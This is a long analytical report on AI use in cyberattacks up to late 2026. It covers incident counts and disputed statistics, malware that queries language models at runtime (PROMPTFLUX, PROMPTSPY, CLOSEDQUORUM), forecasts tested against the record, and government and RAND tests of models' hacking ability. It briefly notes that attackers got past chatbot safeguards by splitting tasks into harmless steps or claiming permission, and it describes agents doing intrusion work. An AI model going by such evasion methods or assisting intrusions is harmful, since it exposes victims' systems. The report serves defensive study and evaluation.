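Officials or security companies linked many attacks to AI in 2026, including the one on the European Commission. Several organisations have tried to measure the trend, but their figures are hard to compare because one counts published reports, another counts attacks by particular groups, and a third counts messages about AI. Some widely repeated claims about AI attacks turned out to be wrong.

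### 289 published incidents

*AI Hacking Incidents*, the database that includes the Japanese teenagers' cases, had 289 entries on 17 November 2026. Daniel Miessler, who writes a newsletter on security and technology, runs it. In *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, Miessler (2026) says he built it over a few weeks to find out how much attackers really use AI. Each entry is one operation since January 2023 that a model developer, security firm, government or news outlet has written about, and in which AI use is stated or credibly suspected. He says he has certainly missed some cases and got others wrong.

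The top grade of evidence, "confirmed", covers 146 entries. This evidence can come from the victim, a government or the main investigator, as well as from the model's developer. Another 110 entries are "strong", meaning a credible company or agency inferred the use of AI from traces such as comments in the code. The other 33 are only "suspected".

| Year | Incidents | AI did attack work | AI only assisted a person |
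| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 67 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 98 |

The share of cases in which "AI did attack work", meaning that AI ran the attack by itself or with some human direction, rose from 16% in 2025 to 45% in 2026.

Only 57 of the 289 incidents, about a fifth, have two or more independent publishers. Another 201 have one, and Miessler knows of the other 31 only through other incident databases. At least 89 of the "confirmed" cases must therefore lack a second independent publisher, so "confirmed" doesn't mean that an outsider has checked the case. These cases may still be accurate, since a model's developer is often the only one who can see what a user asked for.

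The entries also vary widely in severity. In April 2024, someone used a cloned voice to impersonate the chief executive of LastPass, a password manager company, but failed to fool an employee. This counts as one incident, as does the fake video call that cost the engineering firm Arup about $25 million. Judging by their titles, all five entries for 2023 and ten of the 27 for 2024 involve faked voices or faces, so they provide little evidence about language models. Five more of the 2024 entries describe state hacking groups that used ChatGPT, and all five come from a single announcement by OpenAI and Microsoft. If the companies had described the groups as one case, the 2024 total would have been 23.

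### Attacks by AI users and posts about AI

CrowdStrike, a large security company, published the best-known growth figure in February 2026. Palmer (2026), in *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*, reports that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose 89% between 2024 and 2025, and describes this as a near-doubling of AI-enabled attacks.

The 89% increase that CrowdStrike reported in attacks by AI-enabled groups could include attacks that didn't involve AI. Suppose a group carries out 100 attacks a year, and an analyst discovers that its members translate their emails with a chatbot. If CrowdStrike then classes the group as AI-enabled, all 100 attacks could enter the count. The count would also rise if a group that already used AI carried out more attacks. The percentage also doesn't show how many attacks there were, since an increase from 9 to 17 and one from 900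 to 1,700 are both 89%. CrowdStrike was fairly restrained about what the attackers gained, finding that they used AI to improve existing methods rather than to invent new ones.

The claim became stronger as others repeated it. The OECD's monitor, which collects news about harm from AI, logged CrowdStrike's annual report as a separate entry with an AI-generated summary. The entry's headline, *AI-Enabled Cyberattacks Surge, Slashing Breakout Times to Under 30 Minutes* (2026), credits AI with the speed at which intruders move beyond the first machine they break into. But a yearly average of 29 minutes doesn't show whether intruders with AI were faster than those without it. Anyone who counts the monitor's entries would also count this summary of earlier attacks as a new event.

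Flashpoint, which monitors criminal forums and chat channels, gives a much larger number in its *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026). It recorded over 22 million posts that discussed or advertised AI for criminal purposes in the first half of 2026, or about 120,000 a day. That six-month total is roughly a fifth of the number of posts in the Cambridge archive, which covers all subjects and more than 15 years.

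Much of the difference probably comes from where Flashpoint looked. It found that sellers of criminal AI mainly use messaging services such as Telegram, and it describes "high-density spamming" there. A seller who posts the same advertisement in 500 channels could add 500 posts to the total without finding a customer. Flashpoint also relied on software to pick out the posts, and the Cambridge researchers' experience shows that software can badly misjudge this kind of material. The 22 million figure measures talk and advertising and can't be converted into a number of attacks.

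Flashpoint also argues that criminals now discuss AI less in public because they can run it privately. That may be true, but then the company could interpret either a rise or a fall in posts as evidence of growing use. Its claim that criminals are systematically developing their own models is also hard to reconcile with Google Threat Intelligence Group's finding in February that they struggled to do so and relied on existing models.

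### How reports can double while attacks stay level

An attack gets into a database like Miessler's only if somebody recognises that AI was involved and then somebody publishes it. The number of reported incidents is therefore:

reported incidents = attacks with AI × share recognised × share of those published

In this invented example, the number of attacks doesn't change at all:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
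| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks that use AI | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Investigators recognise the AI | 10%, or 100 | 16%, or 160 |
| Somebody publishes the case | 50% of those, or 50 | 65% of those, or 104 |

Reports more than double because two modest increases multiply (1.6 × 1.3 = 2.08). Miessler's total for 2026 was already 2.2 times the 2025 total with six weeks of the year left.

Both shares probably rose in 2026. Anthropic added detectors, Artex sometimes left its own name in a victim's records, and journalists had more reason to ask whether an attacker had used AI. Miessler's database is also biased toward recent cases, because he started it in autumn 2026 and had to go back and look for older ones. Minor reports from 2024 are harder to find than recent ones.

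The count could also fall while attacks increase. If attackers switch from Claude to a model on their own server, investigators will recognise fewer cases.

But the rise is unlikely to be only a reporting effect. Cases in which AI only assisted a person grew by less than half, from 67 to 98, while cases in which it did attack work grew sixfold, from 13 to 79. Publishers prefer to report the second kind, since a phishing email written by a chatbot is no longer news, but that preference would have to be very strong to produce a sixfold rise without any change in what attackers did. The recovered prompt logs and the FBI's Artex cases also show agents doing work that nobody had documented in 2024. Attackers' use of agents almost certainly grew, but the database can't show how fast.

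### The claim that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks

In April 2025, researchers from the MIT Sloan School of Management and the security company Safe Security published a working paper, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*. The paper examined more than 2,800 ransomware incidents and attributed about 80% of them to attackers who used AI. MIT Sloan later promoted the figure in an article on its website.

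Security researchers who tracked ransomware groups disputed the paper's account. Kevin Beaumont, one of the most prominent critics, objected that it gave no evidence for describing almost every major ransomware group as an AI user. The paper also included Emotet, malware that had been inactive for years. MIT Sloan took the paper down in November 2025, soon after his criticism.

The figure should have raised doubts even before anyone checked the list of groups. Incident responders usually can't tell whether an intruder used AI, so nobody had the information needed to classify thousands of attacks one by one. Classifying the groups is much easier, but the result then depends on a few labels. If the groups behind four fifths of attacks are labeled AI users, four fifths of attacks count as AI attacks, whether or not AI was used in each one. CrowdStrike's category carries a similar risk, although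 the company at least investigates many of the groups it labels.

Nobody has measured the true share, so the withdrawal doesn't show that it was small, and it may have grown a lot since the paper appeared. Gambit's research on the intruder at the Australian utility showed that ransomware operators do use AI in some cases.

### PromptLock

On 26 August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had discovered the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it called PromptLock. Its researchers had found the program on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for scanning. PromptLock used an open-weight model from OpenAI to write small scripts as it ran. The scripts searched the victim's files, copied them out and encrypted them.

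ESET said from the start that it hadn't seen PromptLock in an attack, and that the program looked like a proof of concept or unfinished work. One of the prompts gave a Bitcoin address for the ransom that apparently belonged to Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's unidentified inventor, so no criminal could have collected the money.

Within days, engineers at New York University explained that they had built PromptLock for a study called *Ransomware 3.0* and uploaded it to VirusTotal during testing, without marking it as academic work. ESET updated its announcement. Its technical analysis had been largely right, but it had mistakenly treated an unknown program on a public website as a sign of what criminals were doing.

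The prototype still showed that the idea could work in a laboratory. The engineers estimated that a complete run would cost about $0.70 at commercial prices. But criminals could already rent ransomware and had little reason to switch to PromptLock.

That November, Google Threat Intelligence Group included PromptLock in a table of malware with new AI capabilities that it had detected in 2025. Google correctly called it an experimental proof of concept but didn't mention the university. Anyone who counted the table's five rows as threats would have included a research project.

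### Malware that queries a model while it runs

Ordinary malware runs commands its author chose in advance. Malware such as PromptLock instead sends a request to a language model during the attack and runs the code it returns. The code can be different every time, which makes it harder for antivirus software to recognise, and in principle the program can adapt to the machine it is on.

Google announced in November 2025 that attackers were using new kinds of AI-enabled malware in active operations. Some of the programs that Google and others have described appeared in real attacks, but several may never have been used outside testing.

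| Malware | What the model does | Seen in a real attack? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewrites the program to avoid detection | No, still in testing when Google reported it |
| PROMPTSTEAL, or LameHug | Writes commands for collecting documents | Yes, in Russian espionage against Ukraine |
| QUIETVAULT | Searches the victim's machine for passwords and keys | Yes |
| HONESTCUE | Writes code that fetches another malicious program | Not established |
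| PROMPTSPY | Chooses what to tap on an Android phone | Not established |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | Chooses the program's next action | Not established |

PROMPTFLUX attracted attention because one version was designed to have Gemini rewrite its entire code every hour. In the samples Google examined, the developer had switched off the self-updating function, and the program couldn't break into a device or network. File names suggested that the developer wanted to make money. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind the program before anyone reported a victim.

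PROMPTSTEAL was the first malware of this kind that Google saw in live use. It queried an open-weight model for Windows commands to gather information about the computer and copy its documents. The requests were fixed in advance, so its developers could have included the commands in the malware instead. According to Palmer, CrowdStrike found no meaningful improvement over traditional malware in effectiveness or sophistication.

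QUIETVAULT is more relevant to ordinary crime. It steals developers' login tokens, then uses any AI tools already installed on the victim's machine to look for more secrets. This is practical because the thief doesn't need an account with a model provider.

The HONESTCUE malware uses Gemini to generate a short piece of code and runs that code in memory, leaving no file for antivirus software to find. Most of its requests to Gemini would look harmless to anyone who didn't know their purpose. Google thought a single person or small group with limited skills was testing it.

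PROMPTSPY makes better use of a model's flexibility. It sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen, and the model replies with the taps or swipes needed to reach a goal. Phone menus differ between manufacturers, so a fixed list of taps would often fail. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in Google's official app store. The group described the program's abilities in detail but didn't report how many phones PROMPTSPY had infected.

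In September 2026, researchers at Cisco Talos described CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency. Fetterman (2026), in *The Closed Quorum*, presents it as the first reported malware of its kind to take orders from AI without a human operator. It queries DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini before each action, and can continue if one is unavailable. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) reports that Talos linked it to forum activity about credit card fraud but couldn't identify its author. Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) stresses that nobody has confirmed its use against a victim.

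A program used in a real attack can also count as AI malware without getting any help from a model. Microsoft found one such program, SesameOp, during an investigation in July 2025. In November, Decipher reported that SesameOp used an OpenAI service to store and retrieve commands. The attackers could have used almost any online storage instead. Another program in Google's table, FRUITSHELL, contains prompts only to confuse security products that use AI.

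Ryan Fetterman of Talos expected a boom in AI-integrated malware when he first read about LameHug. According to TechSpot, he reviewed the field about a year later and found only around nine named families, some of them research projects. He then developed software that looks for traces of AI services in malware samples, and it found about 20 more examples. Families and samples are different units, so the two figures can't be added together. The additional samples were found with a new search method, so they don't show that criminals had begun to write more of this malware.

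The number is probably small partly because most attackers don't need their malware to contact a model. An attacker can run an agent on a separate server and send only finished commands to the victim's machine. Malware that contacts a model directly usually has to carry an API key, which defenders can find and report. It may also stop working if the provider closes the account or the victim's network blocks the connection.

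There is clearer evidence that attackers use agents on their own servers. Miessler also keeps an index of open-source programs that let AI agents carry out attacks. In November 2026 it listed 154 programs, and Miessler had found published reports of 26 groups using 14 of them in real attacks. Seven of the programs were linked to confirmed breaches.

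## Early predictions compared with the record

The first warnings about ChatGPT and cybercrime mostly concerned people who couldn't program. They came within weeks of its release, before anyone had much evidence of how criminals would use it. Later forecasts were more detailed, and several were precise enough to check.

### What the forecasters wrote

In *OpwnAI* (2022), Ben-Moshe, Gekker and Cohen of the security company Check Point warned that easier code generation could help less-skilled attackers launch attacks "effortlessly". Less than three weeks later, Check Point Research's *OPWNAI* (2023) described the first cases from criminal forums and claimed that many criminals using OpenAI's tools had no development skills.

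Only one of Check Point's three main cases clearly supports that claim. A forum member called USDoD posted an encryption script that ChatGPT had helped him finish, and said it was the first script he had ever created, though he already sold stolen databases and access to companies' networks. Another member, who had ChatGPT write a simple program for stealing files, had shared hacking tools before and seemed to be teaching less capable criminals. A third posted code for showing cryptocurrency prices on a dark-web marketplace, but Check Point doesn't describe his skill. The company also cautioned that it was too early to tell whether ChatGPT would become a favourite tool of criminals.

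In *ChatGPT-Written Malware* (2023), the security writer Bruce Schneier thought the code wasn't very good yet but expected the technology to improve. He thought the important point was that it gave unskilled hackers new capabilities.

Europol's *ChatGPT* (March 2023) reports on workshops in which Europol's experts explored how criminals could misuse the chatbot, so it is mainly evidence of what seemed possible. Europol expected faster and more convincing phishing, even from people with only basic English. It thought someone without technical knowledge could already get simple attack tools from ChatGPT and quickly learn about an unfamiliar kind of crime by asking questions. It thought more advanced users might refine or even automate their methods. Europol also suggested that "dark LLMs", models trained to help with harmful tasks, might become a key criminal business model.

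In January 2024, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* made a more careful forecast for the next two years. It rated how much AI would help different attackers at each stage of an attack, on a scale rising from "minimal uplift" through "moderate uplift" and "uplift" to "significant uplift".

| Stage | Organised crime groups | Less-skilled criminals and hacktivists |
| --- | --- | --- |
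| Reconnaissance | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Phishing, other social engineering and passwords | Uplift | Significant uplift (from low base) |
| Malware and exploits | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift (from low base) |
| Lateral movement | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Exfiltration | Uplift | Uplift |

The words "from low base" matter because a novice can improve a lot and still be far behind an expert. The NCSC expected novices to compromise more devices and accounts, but not to gain the ability to move through a company's network.

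The NCSC assessment isn't entirely consistent about who benefits. Its text says that any limited uplift in malware, exploits and lateral movement is highly likely to go only to attackers who are already capable. But its table shows a greater uplift in malware and exploits for novices than for organised crime groups. The table may refer to simple tools and the text to advanced ones, but the NCSC doesn't explain the difference.

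Three weeks later, on 14 February, Microsoft and OpenAI published their first joint disclosure about attackers using OpenAI's models, which provided a baseline of observed use for the forecasts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) reports that five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia mostly used the models to look up public information, translate, find coding errors and do basic programming. OpenAI said this was consistent with earlier tests, in which GPT-4 had added only "limited, incremental capabilities" to what attackers could do with existing tools. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) reports that the company found no particularly novel techniques and no significant attacks using the models it monitored closely.

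The disclosure could hardly have tested the claim about novices. Microsoft started with infrastructure it already associated with known attackers, then shared what it found with OpenAI. Someone with no record wouldn't have turned up in such a search. The five groups also had skilled staff and their own tools, so they needed GPT-4's help less than a beginner would.

The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, again predicted that AI would improve existing methods rather than create new kinds of threat. The NCSC expected the most important development to be in finding and exploiting software flaws. It also expected skilled criminals to get around models' safeguards and sell AI tools as a service, which would help novices improve from a low base. It judged fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely" before 2027 because skilled people would still have to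 take part. The NCSC assigns a range of probabilities to terms such as "unlikely", so one such attack would not prove the forecast wrong. It also warned that technical surprises were likely.

### Five claims tested

These forecasts and the fears they addressed can be summarized as five claims to test against later evidence. The table includes the dates of the main evidence because some verdicts would have been different a year earlier.

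| Claim | Who made it | Verdict | Evidence up to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novices gain most | Check Point and Europol, and the NCSC for the early stages of an attack | Wrong for break-ins up to the end of 2025, unproven since | November 2026 |
| Phishing improves first | Europol and the NCSC | Mostly right about messages, but phishing doesn't start a larger share of breaches | December 2024 for messages, October 2025 for breaches |
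| Criminals build their own models | Europol, as a possibility | Wrong so far, since they mostly resell or adapt existing ones | February 2026 |
| Malware becomes novel | The NCSC, as a possibility for the most capable states | Mostly wrong for criminals | September 2026 |
| Attacks speed up | The NCSC, and Europol for phishing | Right in individual cases, but nobody has measured the average gain | November 2026 |

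#### Phishing

Europol's prediction about phishing was more accurate than the reason it gave. Europol thought that bad spelling and grammar gave scams away and that models would fix these errors. In the large university trial, though, the gain came from personalising emails, not from fluent writing. Language probably mattered more to the Cambodian scammers, who needed translations.

The record also does not clearly show that phishing came first. Check Point's earliest cases involved code, and the groups in the February 2024 disclosure used models for both scripts and phishing drafts. Clear success did come first in fraud. By the end of 2025, forum members had found profitable uses for AI in spam and romance scams, but the Cambridge researchers still saw little effect on hacking.

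#### Criminals' own models

Europol correctly predicted that people would sell chatbots without safeguards, but these never became a key part of cybercrime. Most of the products researchers examined were wrappers around somebody else's model. The NCSC understood the economics better. In 2024 it wrote that public models had already largely removed the need for attackers to build their own, and in 2025 it said most groups would almost certainly use or repurpose existing ones.

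Europol's experts also found in 2023 that they could get around ChatGPT's safeguards by splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking steps. Cisco Talos found attackers still doing this in 2026, although simply claiming to have permission was often enough.

#### New malware

No forecaster firmly predicted that criminals would invent new kinds of malware. In 2024 the NCSC thought AI could generate malware that evaded security filters, but only if it was trained on good exploit data, which perhaps only the most capable states had.

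Attackers found they could evade security software without special data by having ordinary models rewrite a program each time the software caught it. The intruder who tried nine versions in two hours against Brazilian financial organisations probably worked this way. Anthropic describes a more automated version in a Russian espionage operation, where AI agents checked whether security products recognised the group's malware and were designed to keep rebuilding it until the products no longer did. The rewritten programs may do nothing new when they run, but defenders who rely on recognising old files have much the same problem with them as with new malware. The NCSC's 2025 forecast came closer to predicting this, since it mentioned rapid changes to malware to avoid detection.

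AI developers continued to report modest gains for attackers for some time. In October 2025, OpenAI found that its models weren't giving attackers new offensive capabilities, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025). Michael Flossman, who leads the company's threat intelligence engineering, told reporters that the gains were small improvements in efficiency, according to Scripps News. In February 2026, OpenAI still said that attackers typically combined AI with traditional tools such as websites and social media accounts.

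By then, the absence of new techniques was a poor measure of the danger. The attacker who broke into Mexican government networks used public techniques. A few attacks since then have used new ones, such as the hacktivist's WordPress attack.

#### Speed

One of the NCSC's most accurate predictions, made in 2024, was that attackers would use AI to find the most valuable files in a victim's network. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that an extortionist had used Claude to study victims' finances before setting a ransom, and in June 2026 a suspected ransomware operator asked Claude which databases mattered most.

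The NCSC also predicted more attacks on known software flaws that owners hadn't fixed. The share of breaches that began with a software flaw did rise in Verizon's data, but Verizon couldn't show whether AI contributed.

The forecast about full automation is harder to judge. Google reported what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack in November 2026, before the end of the NCSC's forecast period. But the NCSC was writing about *advanced* attacks, and this one left plenty of evidence behind, so the forecast still holds on a strict reading. The expectation that skilled people would have to stay involved looks much weaker, because agents had already worked for hours with little supervision in other attacks.

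Assessments of how attackers use agents also go out of date quickly. In March 2026, Microsoft wrote that attackers were experimenting with agents but hadn't yet used them at scale, partly because the agents were unreliable. Eight months later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in attacks using agentic frameworks across several sectors.

### Do sophisticated attacks still need sophisticated attackers?

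Recent reports seem to disagree about how much an attacker's skill still matters. Anthropic says that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, while Talos says that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they can achieve with AI. Hughes and colleagues found that low-skill forum members got little use out of AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts. The NCSC said in November 2026 that agents weren't exploiting any new weaknesses.

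Anthropic's and Talos's findings conflict partly because they compared different things. Anthropic compared attacks made with AI to what similar attacks would have required a year earlier, while Talos compared people who all used AI. Both can be right, because if models help everyone, a novice may now manage an attack that used to take an expert, while today's experts remain well ahead of novices.

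The NCSC's statement is about weaknesses rather than people. A badly protected server can be a familiar problem and still be safe from a particular novice until an agent finds it and works out how to get in. Martin reports that the same NCSC post credited agentic frameworks with "an uplift in capability". Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, similarly says the threat is growing because attackers can now find and exploit at scale the weaknesses that organisations used to tolerate.

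The researchers also studied different people. The Cambridge forums are open to anyone, and many of their members may never attempt a break-in, while Anthropic chose its most notable cases. If one forum member in a thousand became a capable intruder with Claude's help, Anthropic might well write about that person, but someone reading the forums would mostly find the other 999.

Timing explains some of the difference between Cambridge and the others. The main Cambridge sample ended on 10 December 2025, before most of the attacks in Anthropic's September report and well before Artex appeared. Hughes and colleagues later added data up to 10 July 2026, but they read only 575 threads for the update, far fewer than for the main study. A language model had chosen 548 of them, and in the main study, threads chosen this way had proved misleading on their own. The evidence for the conclusions about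 2026 is therefore weaker than the evidence for those about earlier years.

Anthropic and Talos published a month apart and both studied people using agents, so timing can't explain why they disagree. Their commercial interests don't explain much either. Anthropic sells capable models and Talos' parent company sells protection against attacks, so both might gain from reporting that beginners are dangerous, but only Anthropic reports this. Publishers' interests probably affect their headlines more than the events they describe. The NCSC, for example, has long advised organisations to get the basics right, and the absence of new weaknesses supports that advice.

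Anthropic's examples don't fully support its headline. Anthropic describes a hacktivist, several criminals and a state espionage operator, each of whom ran campaigns that it says would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. But a state espionage operator is not an unsophisticated attacker, the hacktivist built a custom scanner, and the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates belonged to an established criminal business. These cases are good evidence that one person can now do the work of a team, but weaker evidence for Check Point and Europol's prediction that an unskilled person would be able to do the work of a skilled one.

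The logs that OALABS recovered are better evidence for Anthropic's claim. They show that a man with modest skills broke into at least 14 companies using vague instructions. But the least skilled people in Talos' study struggled to keep a single tool working. Sources therefore still disagree about how far a typical low-skill actor can get with a current agent. Published cases can't settle the question because they include too few people who tried and failed.

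#### Help from a finished product

The early forecasters may have been wrong mainly about how novices would benefit. Europol imagined a beginner using ChatGPT to learn a new kind of crime, and Check Point imagined one asking it for malware. On the Cambridge forums, neither use helped beginners much, partly because ready-made scripts served them better.

But a ready-made product can now contain an agent, as Artex does. The NCSC predicted something close to this in May 2025, but it expected criminals to sell such tools as a service. Artex was developed by a security engineer, who first released it openly.

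The forecast that language models would make low-skilled attackers more capable was premature, though it may yet come true. Up to the end of 2025, there was little sign that beginners in general had become able to break into networks, although a few may have. In 2026 the tools changed enough to make a large gain plausible, but nobody has shown that beginners were behind the main Artex attacks. The claim that novices gain the most remains unproven, because the largest documented operations mostly involved people with some experience.

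### Many novices or a few experts

The group whose skills improve most isn't necessarily the one that causes most of the extra damage. A simple formula separates the two questions:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Anthropic's three measures of uplift fit the formula fairly well. Speed and scale mostly increase the number of attempts, since an attacker who finishes sooner can move on to another victim. Depth increases the harm from each success. The formula can also include the number of people who try, which those measures leave out.

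In this invented example, AI gives 10,000 novices a slightly better chance of success. It also lets 50 experts attack twice as many targets and succeed more often.

| | Novices without AI | Novices with AI | Experts without AI | Experts with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts in a year | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Chance of success | 0.1% | 0.3% | 10% | 15% |
| Successful attacks | 100 | 300 | 100 | 300 |
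| Harm per success | $10,000 | $10,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected harm | $1 million | $3 million | $20 million | $60 million |

The experts cause an extra $40 million of harm and the novices an extra $2 million, even though successful attacks rise from 100 to 300 in both groups. The row for chance of success, read alone, makes novices appear to gain most, because their chance triples while the experts' rises by only half.

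The result depends heavily on the number of attempts. With AI, each attempt by a novice causes $30 of expected harm (0.3% of $10,000). To cause as much extra harm as the experts, the novices would need to make about 1.37 million attempts a year, or 137 each instead of 10. That would be a lot of work by hand, but not for an agent that scans the internet automatically. A finished product such as Artex could therefore add more harm by increasing the number of attempts novices make than by making them more skilful.

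The real number would rise less neatly. If thousands of people run the same framework, their agents will find many of the same weak systems, and the chance of success will fall as owners fix them or other thieves get there first. Stolen data would also lose value if everyone tried to sell it at once. This is the saturation stage in the model the Cambridge researchers used.

The formula can't yet produce a real estimate for either group because the evidence for its parts is uneven. There are many examples of agents increasing the number of attempts. Success rates are available for only a few attackers, such as the hacktivist, and usually without a comparable figure for the same person before AI. The harm from each success is the least certain part, because reports of break-ins seldom include what the victim lost or whether anyone paid.

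An average can also hide a rare disaster. If one of the novices' 300 successful attacks caused $50 million of damage, their total would rise from $3 million to about $53 million, close to the experts' $60 million. An agent might lead an inexperienced attacker to such a target by accident, as Claude nearly did at the Mexican water utility.

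## What the record implies for tests of models' cyber capabilities

Records of past attacks come too late to guide the release of a new model, so developers and governments also test models directly. They give models isolated hacking puzzles, have them attack simulated networks, or compare people working with and without a model. Evidence from real crimes can improve these tests by showing which parts of an attack are hard for criminals and which they can already buy.

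### Hacking puzzles

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a small, self-contained system and find a hidden piece of text, the "flag". These challenges are cheap to run and easy to score, and each tests a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses puzzles to estimate the length of the tasks a model can complete by itself. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) explains the method. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of its tasks and estimated the times for the rest. It then worked out the task length at which each model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length for the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, roughly a sixfold increase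 per year.

Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than this trend predicted. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, which take experts 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt. AISI had limited how much text the models could process. Without the limit, they succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a time.

Models still seem to find challenges that involve avoiding detection difficult. In September 2026, the testing company Irregular found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved all of Irregular's isolated challenges in attacking networks and in finding and exploiting flaws. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* scores the model at only 52% for evasion, almost the same as the previous model's 51%. This fits the evidence from real attacks that agents are fast but noisy.

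### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which AISI publicised in spring 2026, covers two ranges, one with a 32-step attack on a company and the other with a 7-step attack on industrial controls. The company range, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. AISI later wrote a joint post with the NCSC about how defenders could use the same technology, and announced the post in *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*.

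The study tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Performance rose steadily with each tenfold increase in the amount of text a model could process, and going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. An attacker can get this improvement without technical skill by spending more money or using a stolen API key.

No model had completed The Last Ones before April 2026. By December, two models had solved a much harder range, Zero Energy.

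| Range | Model | Runs solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that its staff hadn't planted a route into the Zero Energy network, unlike in The Last Ones. According to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Zero Energy imitates a company doing sensitive research, with separate login systems for its offices, administrators and researchers. The models started without a working login and had to obtain the hash (a scrambled form) of the password belonging to the research network's main administrator.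 They formed and tested hypotheses about the defences and built their own tools.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The five hours in the headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, therefore can't be the length of a typical run.

Some of the conditions made the attack easier. AISI disabled the models' safeguards, switched off some Windows security features that didn't work well in the simulation, and had nobody responding to alarms. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. However, Zero Energy had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems, which are where many real intruders get in. The result is strong evidence that these models can solve unfamiliar security problems without help, but it doesn't show how likely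 an attack on a real company is to succeed.

AISI's result also seems to conflict with Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra didn't succeed against fully hardened targets. But the two organisations used different targets, and "hardened" has no fixed meaning. AISI also gave GPT-6 Astra a lot of time, and its median successful run there took 42.6 hours.

### Trials with people

A range shows what a model can do, but not what a particular person can do with it. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of this, which AISI commissioned from the research organisation RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three chains of hacking tasks. Half could use leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI.

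Most of the differences were too small to rule out chance. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical experience. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. The novices' advantage was largest on the first questions. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave novices some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both.

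Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI, so those chains were a weak test of uplift. A model could have helped people a great deal without getting them to the end. Safeguards also affected the result. Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those participants had to follow up at least three times.

RAND's researchers then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had eight hours. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and intervened only when a process got stuck.

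This is a remarkable change, but no novices took part in the second study. Its title depends on the reasonable assumption that a novice could install Claude Code and type similar prompts. One model also benefited from progress another had left on the target, so at least that run didn't show what the model could do alone. And the challenges supplied a target and a goal, whereas a criminal has to choose a victim and find a way to make money.

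In a large hacking competition, however, AI agents helped elite teams most, while less-skilled teams did worse with AI. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* compares 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams on 36 challenges over three days. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* that AI-assisted teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks overall, and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams.

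Unlike RAND's participants, these teams weren't randomly assigned. Weaker players may have been more likely to enter as AI teams, which would make AI seem to hurt beginners' performance. Hack The Box, which ran the competition, also sells security training, so it benefits from the message that skill still matters. Neither study settles whether novices gain most, and field evidence hasn't settled it either.

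### Where attacks are expensive

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tried to base their tests on what attackers were doing. For *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, they analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven kinds of attack to represent the threat: phishing, malware, flooding a service with traffic, intercepting communications, two common attacks on websites, and zero-days.

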